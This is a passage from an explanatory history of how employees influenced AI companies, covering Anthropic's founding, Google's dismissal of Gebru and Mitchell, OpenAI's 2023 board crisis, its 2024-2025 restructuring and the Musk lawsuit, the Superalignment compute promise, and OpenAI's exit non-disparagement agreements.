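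One of OpenAI's most senior researchers made this specific demand before the decision and won a promise, but the final contract undercut it. Microsoft's veto gave an investor power over the most complete form of help, a merger with a rival. It did not formally remove the Charter's clause, since OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging with it. The clause is still in the Charter, but in his 2026 principles Altman expects periods of collaboration with other AGI developers and makes no commitment to stop competing.

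In June 2020, eleven months after Brockman had argued against a product, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). The API lets customers send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's response without holding its weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: revenue would help pay for research, smaller businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who abused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the launch with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

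OpenAI had lost goodwill through its secrecy over GPT-2 and earned no money from it. Keeping GPT-3's weights private served both safety and revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Brockman and two colleagues who worked on turning research into products were the announcement's named authors, and none of the three had signed the GPT-2 post. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

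### Why Amodei and his colleagues left

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, by then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister and several colleagues, and they launched Anthropic in 2021. Accounts of why they left differ in emphasis.

One explanation, reported by Fortune, is that the founders left partly because they feared OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 was consistent with this. The company said that Amodei and his colleagues expected their new project to focus less on product development and more on research, and that it supported the move.

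Amodei has put more weight on trust. In a 2025 podcast interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he had lost faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him decided on governance, safety studies and release. In 2026 he asked an interviewer why you would argue with someone you don't trust "when you don't have the same vision", according to Teluguz's *Anthropic CEO Explains Why He Left OpenAI*. He added that he was "completely at peace" with the two companies going their own ways (Business Today, 2026).

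According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Altman's biographer Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also a personal rivalry. Amodei and Brockman had clashed for years over whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, which Amodei found unacceptable, and over control of the language-model projects. Amodei also felt that others denied him recognition and kept him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

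These explanations are compatible. A contract dispute becomes a question of trust if one side believes the other misdescribed the contract, and people who feel shut out have more reason to doubt promises. The Microsoft episode supports the safety and trust accounts, but the evidence for it comes largely from the notes and memory of a man who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. He also stayed at OpenAI for about a year and a half after the episode. The safety researchers spent a long time trying to change the company from inside, so it is too simple to say that they fled a reckless company as soon as it turned commercial.

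It also leaves out that they helped build what OpenAI sold. Amodei says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were originally a by-product of safety research. He and future Anthropic founders were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method did not work on smaller models, so they scaled the models up, which also showed everyone else what larger models could do.

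### What their departure changed

The departure did not visibly slow OpenAI, which kept selling access to its models and taking Microsoft's money. In October 2025 it replaced the capped-profit arrangement with conventional equity. Hirschman's school example fits well here, because the people best placed to argue for caution left and argued for it elsewhere.

The effects on the wider industry were much larger, but mixed. Amodei argues that Anthropic started a "race to the top". He says its Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable, made it easier for people inside other companies to argue for similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within the following year. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's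 example was not the only pressure.

Critics say instead that the split gave the field another well-funded competitor. The most concrete evidence concerns the launch of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that after rumours spread that Anthropic was building a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. If the report is right, researchers who had left partly over the pace of releases unintentionally helped to speed one up. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, during 2022, partly to avoid hastening a race, but this could not reassure a competitor that expected a launch.

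Nobody can measure how much Anthropic's founding sped up the industry. Google had its own money, researchers and language models, and GPT-3 was public knowledge before the founders left OpenAI. Founding Anthropic probably intensified competition and also spread some safety practices. The founders gained control over Anthropic's decisions but had less influence over OpenAI's.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

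As Amodei's group was preparing to leave OpenAI, Google was in a dispute with the leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They had written a paper with several colleagues and with researchers at the University of Washington, including the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that very large language models consumed a lot of energy and absorbed prejudice from training data too vast for anyone to document. It also argued that the models could mislead readers, because they produced fluent text by stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Google was developing such models and already used them in search.

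In November 2020, after the paper had been submitted to a conference, Google vice president Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's treatment of minority staff and telling colleagues that their diversity work was achieving nothing.

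On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Kacholia had written that the company accepted her resignation, and that it took effect immediately because parts of the group email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru replied publicly that she had not resigned and had only proposed to discuss terms. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He said the paper left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers disputed his account of the rules. Nicolas Le Roux wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

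Gebru had offered to leave under certain conditions, and Google ended her employment at once without negotiating, so the dispute over the word "resignation" matters less than it might seem. It is harder to determine whether the paper's quality or its message prompted the review. Conferences have their own expert reviewers to catch missing citations, and this one accepted the paper. Reuters reported later that December that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020 and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. That makes Gebru's suspicion more credible, though it does not establish why managers acted in her case.

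Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a protest letter. The signatories wanted managers to explain how they had rejected the paper, and Google Research to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Members of Gebru's team separately demanded, among other things, that Google offer to take her back in a more senior role. On 9 December, Pichai apologised that her departure had made some employees question their place at Google. He promised to examine what had happened but did not offer to reinstate her.

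In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true, since copying files may break a security rule whatever the motive.

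On the same day, Dean told staff the results of the internal inquiry, which Google did not publish. The company would tie senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and streamline its approval of research papers. Reuters reported that at a staff meeting the following week, managers promised clearer rules by midyear and a questionnaire to help researchers judge which projects needed extra review. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics process was confusing.

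Staff pressure very probably helped bring about these changes, because they addressed complaints in the protest letter and followed directly from the inquiry Pichai had promised in response to the uproar. Members of Congress had also written to Google, and journalists covered the case widely. But the changes were procedural, and Google kept both the sensitive-topics review and its power to stop a paper. About two-thirds as many people signed the letter as had opposed Maven, but they were asking Google to give up control over what its researchers could say about its products, which was harder to concede than a small contract.

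"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021 despite Google's attempt to suppress it, with Mitchell credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute brought it far more readers than a conference paper normally gets. Gebru's former manager at Google, Samy Bengio, resigned in April. In December, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, with money from charitable foundations, to study AI outside the companies that build it.

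## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 board crisis and the restructuring of 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 almost every employee of OpenAI threatened to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board gave way within two days. No other known protest at an AI company has drawn such a large share of the workforce or succeeded so quickly. But the employees were opposing the nonprofit board, whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its investors. When OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, a small group of former employees tried to stop it.

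### Complaints from senior staff

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board, which controlled the capped-profit company, had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, by then chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. None of them held equity in OpenAI. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove another director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

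Much of the case against Altman came from his own executives. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, first complained to him directly. In a document dated September 2022, she told him that constant panic about projects and goals "generates chaos and churn", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). She later gave Sutskever screenshots of messages. The three independent directors had asked him for supporting evidence, so he put the screenshots in a 52-page memo to them, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

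Sutskever explained this under oath in October 2025, in pre-trial questioning for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but waited until several departures left a board on which most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". He withheld the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to end the discussions if he learned of them.

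Other employees had complained. Senior leaders had described Altman as psychologically abusive, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Daily Beast. Staff approached directors warily because they feared the consequences if Altman found out, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*.

The directors had grievances of their own. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She has also said that Altman gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She testified that there was no single cause for Altman's removal, but that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy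 businessperson’*, 2026). Altman told the same court that he was honest.

The dismissal was therefore partly a success for staff influence. Two senior employees gave evidence to the people with the power to act, and Sutskever got the result he wanted. But some of the evidence was weak. One section of the memo accused Altman of misrepresenting a company lawyer's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never asked the lawyer. He testified that it "didn't occur to me" to speak to others named in the memo either, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

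### Five days in November

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November. On Friday OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours. OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, according to a book extract by Hagey that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises.

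By Saturday the directors were discussing both Altman's return and a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the merger and that he himself was "very unhappy about it". The merger talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her view had a legal basis, since the directors had a duty to the mission and the Charter described circumstances in which OpenAI would stop competing. To the staff, her reply meant that the board might accept the loss of their jobs and shares.

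Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati wanted to rehire them. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

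The directors held out for another day. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Toner later said that a company lawyer had also tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

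OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was back in charge. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board that also included the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. Altman also agreed to an investigation.

### Why almost everyone signed

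The signers demanded that every director resign, new independent directors take over, and Altman and Brockman return. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. This wording didn't commit anyone to leaving, so signing was much easier than resigning.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, and hundreds supported him publicly on social media. But his two main internal critics also signed the letter, for reasons other than loyalty. Murati, who signed first, testified in 2026 that Altman had sometimes deceived her, but also that she had feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

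The board's silence made this fear worse. Employees could see what the dismissal was doing to the company but knew almost nothing about the reasons for it. In the letter, published in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, they accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. Murati did not tell colleagues what she had told the board. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had also misjudged the staff, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way".

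Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, in which staff could sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The offer was due to close in early December and valued the company at $86 billion, about three times the roughly $29 billion valuation in a sale earlier in 2023. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The tender gave longer-serving staff a strong reason to sign. It is a weaker explanation for the many people who had joined that year and probably could not sell yet, although their shares also depended on OpenAI's survival.

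Some employees signed the letter under social pressure. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that people identified as current employees described "intense peer pressure". Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused stood out, and Altman might soon be their boss again. According to Wccftech, staff later told Business Insider that the threat to move to Microsoft was a bluff, since most did not want to work there.

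The letter was not entirely spontaneous either, although almost all the staff chose to sign it. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Field describes one in which Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it would make no difference because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She later called the letter "our petition" in a message to a Microsoft executive. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it.

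Fear that OpenAI would collapse seems the best single explanation for the signatures, because it accounts for signers who distrusted Altman as well as those who admired him. The tender offer meant staff would lose more money in a collapse, and peer pressure probably turned a large majority into a nearly unanimous one. The 97% figure is good evidence that staff rejected the board's handling of the crisis, but much weaker evidence of how many trusted Altman.

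### How much the letter mattered

The signers stated their demand before the board reversed itself, and they got most of what they wanted. Altman returned as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, though D'Angelo stayed and Altman lost his own seat.

Testimony also suggests that staff influenced the outcome. Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he changed his mind because OpenAI might collapse. That risk depended on staff leaving. When he signed the employees' letter, Murati told Microsoft that the board was close to resigning.

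But the board was also under unusually strong pressure from elsewhere. On Saturday, two days before the letter, the directors had discussed reinstating Altman. Investors wanted him back, and Fortune (2023) argued that Microsoft had forced the board to act by guaranteeing jobs to all OpenAI staff. That guarantee made the staff's threat to leave believable. Other companies were recruiting too. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of researchers who left. The situation closely fits Belfield's definition of bargaining power, because a breakdown in negotiations would have ruined OpenAI, while its employees could have found well-paid work within days.

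Microsoft's offer would have been far less threatening if the staff had wanted to stay. The employees were very probably necessary to Altman's return, but they did not bring it about alone. Altman still runs OpenAI, and Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dismissal like the one in 2023.

### A board with safety duties

The evidence that the crisis was a fight between safety and profit is mixed. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety,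 the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

Murati's testimony fits this account, since she called her concerns "completely management related". Toner's fits it less well, as she said Altman misinformed the directors about safety procedures. If he did, his honesty was itself a safety issue, because part-time directors could not check most of what he told them.

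The public cannot judge the investigation properly because OpenAI never released a full report. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that no written report existed. The magazine also published a text message in which Altman suggested to Nadella that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the board and that Taylor handle the investigation. Those three became the board. This raises reasonable doubt about how independent the investigation was, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

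Whatever the directors' motives, staff had defeated the only body that could legally overrule OpenAI's management to protect its mission. The board kept that legal power, but future directors would know that if they dismissed the chief executive, nearly all of OpenAI's employees might leave. Even people who worked on safety had joined the revolt. Jan Leike, who co-led research on controlling advanced AI with Sutskever, publicly called for the directors to resign. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024.

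### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's investors also wanted a more ordinary structure. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert its business within two years. A later round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink by half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses, which would run its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on causes such as health and education. It would no longer control the company, so the nonprofit's directors would lose the power they had used against Altman.

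Opposition came from several directions, and most of it began before former employees organised.

| Who | What they did | Power over the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Began examining the plan in 2024 | Could go to court to block it |
| Elon Musk | Sued in 2024 and bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 | Depended on winning in court |
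| Meta | Urged California to stop the conversion in December 2024 | None |
| Californian charities and foundations | Petitioned their attorney general in early 2025 | None |
| Former OpenAI employees | Filed a court brief and signed a public letter in April 2025 | None |

The two attorneys general had authority because charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

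### What the former employees added

On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case inform the judge. The former employees argued that OpenAI could not give up nonprofit control without violating its mission, and described how it had used its structure to recruit and reassure staff. In late 2020, around the time Amodei and his colleagues were leaving, Altman told a staff meeting, by their account, that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount" in ensuring that safety and public benefit came before short-term profit.

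Outside campaigners could not have supplied this evidence. If OpenAI had recruited people by promising that a charity would stay in charge, the structure was more than a tax arrangement that managers could later discard.

Less than two weeks later, about ten former employees joined Nobel laureates, law professors and AI researchers in signing an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, helped to organise it. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the conversion and protect the nonprofit's control. They pointed out that the converted company's directors would have to weigh investors' returns against the mission, and that the public would lose its claim on profits above the caps.

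OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would grow along with the business. It had also pointed out that some critics now worked for Anthropic. According to Goldman in Fortune, the letter's organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it did. At least one signatory of the court brief was an Anthropic employee, so it was fair to ask whether rivalry played a part in that document, but rivalry does not explain why people who didn't work at Anthropic agreed.

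On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The former employees had made their demand before the decision, which went some way towards meeting it, but Taylor did not name them. The attorneys general, who could take OpenAI to court, had been examining the plan for months. A federal judge had added to the pressure in March by offering Musk an early trial, although she refused to block the conversion in the meantime.

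The attorneys general forced the decision, and former staff probably strengthened the case for it. The staff gave officials inside knowledge of what OpenAI had promised, but no public document shows that this changed either attorney general's position. The outcome might well have been the same without the former staff's help.

OpenAI also conceded less than it appeared to. Investors still got conventional shares without caps on their returns, which they needed most. A week after the announcement, the organisers of "Not For Private Gain" wrote to the attorneys general again, arguing that the revised plan would leave the nonprofit with weaker control than before.

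### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing terms with both attorneys general. The main ones on control and safety were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
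- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe meetings of the company's board but does not sit on it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The second term addressed one of the campaigners' main objections, at least on safety. The attorneys general had their own reasons to insist on it. In September they had written to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT heavily, and warned that its safeguards had not worked.

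How well the terms protect the public depends on who applies them. Almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The foundation's stake in the company fell from about 26% at the start to 22.5% by 2026, but its power to choose directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Olson noted in April 2026 that the nonprofit board was still in control but was pushing the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

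Current employees took little public part in this dispute. They stood to gain from shares with no cap on returns, and in October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. One exception was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who spoke out publicly that month after OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed several nonprofit critics for evidence of links to Musk. The critics included Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had supported the campaign. Achiam wrote that the move "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career. OpenAI defended the subpoenas.

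### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could still have undone the settlement. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a money-making business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

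The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" because there was enough evidence for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

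The jurors ruled only on timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). They never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the former employees' argument about what OpenAI had promised them remains untested. Musk announced an appeal the next day, and no court appears to have ruled on it yet. Unless he wins, the foundation keeps control on the terms the attorneys general negotiated.

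## Safety departures, exit agreements and the right to warn, 2024 to 2026

### The 20% promise

In July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and announced that the company was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

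Sutskever and Leike expected training based on human feedback to stop working once people could no longer follow what the models were doing. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale, which would require a lot of hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, said the promise was also a key part of how OpenAI recruited many of the team's members.

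The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI could spread it over four years. If the company had secured 100 units by that date and had 1,000 units four years later, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the new total. Leike and Sutskever also expected "many teams to contribute", so it was unclear whether their own team would get all of it.

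Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that amount. Six people familiar with its work said that it got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but it closed the team before the fourth year. According to daily.dev's summary in *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power.

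OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was a different promise, and much easier to keep, because work on the safety of existing products could count towards it.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, although another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. He had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, so the staff revolt that saved Altman's job probably also weakened the safety researchers who had joined it.

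Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

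Leike's team had asked for a specific resource that OpenAI had publicly promised, and did not get it. His resignation made the dispute public but did not save the team. Later that month, OpenAI created a safety and security committee that included Altman, and Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research.

### Counting the departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up".

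The figure is an estimate that Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, made four months after he left. He decided who belonged in the group, which did not include everyone who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products. Still, the estimate is plausible. Goldman named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Those ten would account for most of the roughly 14 departures if all of them were in Kokotajlo's original 30.

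Their reasons are less certain. Kokotajlo suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic to focus on alignment, said publicly that a lack of support for that research was not his reason for leaving. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but neither confirmed nor disputed the number. Other staff left that autumn, including Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness.

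### How the exit agreements worked

Departing employees had a financial reason not to explain why they left. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits, and vested units were normally theirs to keep. But OpenAI's termination papers required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes. In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign.

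The release included a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces the main terms. The signer promised never to make disparaging statements likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, and accepted liability for "all damages" from breaking the agreement. The signer also had to keep its terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they were staying quiet. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the units, or OpenAI could let them keep the units but exclude them from the tender offers that were the main way to turn units into cash.

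*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* identified, by matching names, more than 500 former staff who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement. The true number could be higher or lower, because the list of names was incomplete and nobody outside OpenAI could see who had signed. Several people on the original list wrote to say they had never signed one. Others on it were by then evaluating AI models or advising governments, roles in which a secret promise not to criticise a leading developer could be a serious conflict of interest.

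Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. When he resigned, he refused to sign the papers and told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He expected to lose all of the equity.

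OpenAI changed course within a week of the first press report.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo resigns and refuses to sign |
| 17 May | Kelsey Piper of Vox reveals the agreements |
| 18 May | Altman apologises and says he did not know about the threat to equity |
| 22 May | Vox publishes company documents, and executives answer questions at a staff meeting |
| 23 May | OpenAI tells former employees that it will not cancel their units |

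Altman wrote in his apology that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the apology). He also claimed not to have known about the threat to do so, but Gizmodo noted that he and other executives had signed documents containing it. The signatures made his claim harder to believe, although they do not prove that he had read or remembered every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, later told a court in a declaration that Fortune (2025) quoted that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

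On 23 May OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

### Was this the clearest case of staff influence?

Kokotajlo objected before OpenAI changed its policy, and the change let him keep both his equity and his freedom to speak. Current employees also put pressure on the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox article. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Altman and two other executives answered questions about the contracts at the meeting on 22 May, one day before OpenAI released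 former staff from the non-disparagement clauses.

No document shows which pressure mattered most. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI "only course-corrected under public pressure", and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also credits media coverage. But much of the outside pressure started with insiders, as it had with Maven. Former employees had given Vox the story, and Kokotajlo could discuss his treatment only because he had refused to sign the exit agreement.

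Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, the company had begun to reconsider before any journalist wrote about it. That would also have been around the time that Kokotajlo refused to sign, so his refusal may have drawn attention to the clause. Whatever started the review, publicity very probably explains why OpenAI finished it in six days.

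OpenAI also lost little by giving way. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, and Beth Barnes, a former employee, reported legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Keeping the threat to cancel units would have hurt recruitment and morale, because every employee would eventually leave and face it. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* (Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes one person who had resigned and written to colleagues that their trust in OpenAI's leaders was "completely broken".

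OpenAI released many former employees from the clause, but not all in the same way. Some received an email that freed them from it, while others learned only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" it. At least one was unsure whether he could say he had been released, since he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Piper checked with about half a dozen former employees she had already interviewed. All of them had been freed, and she was confident that OpenAI had retracted the contract widely.

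This is probably the clearest case of people inside an AI company quickly getting what they asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that staff could change safety decisions. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in the same month that it dropped a threat against its critics. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained, so former staff could criticise OpenAI using public information but could not freely reveal what they had seen. Barnes thought those agreements, and the informal ways laboratories could make life difficult for critics, discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did.

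### The right to warn

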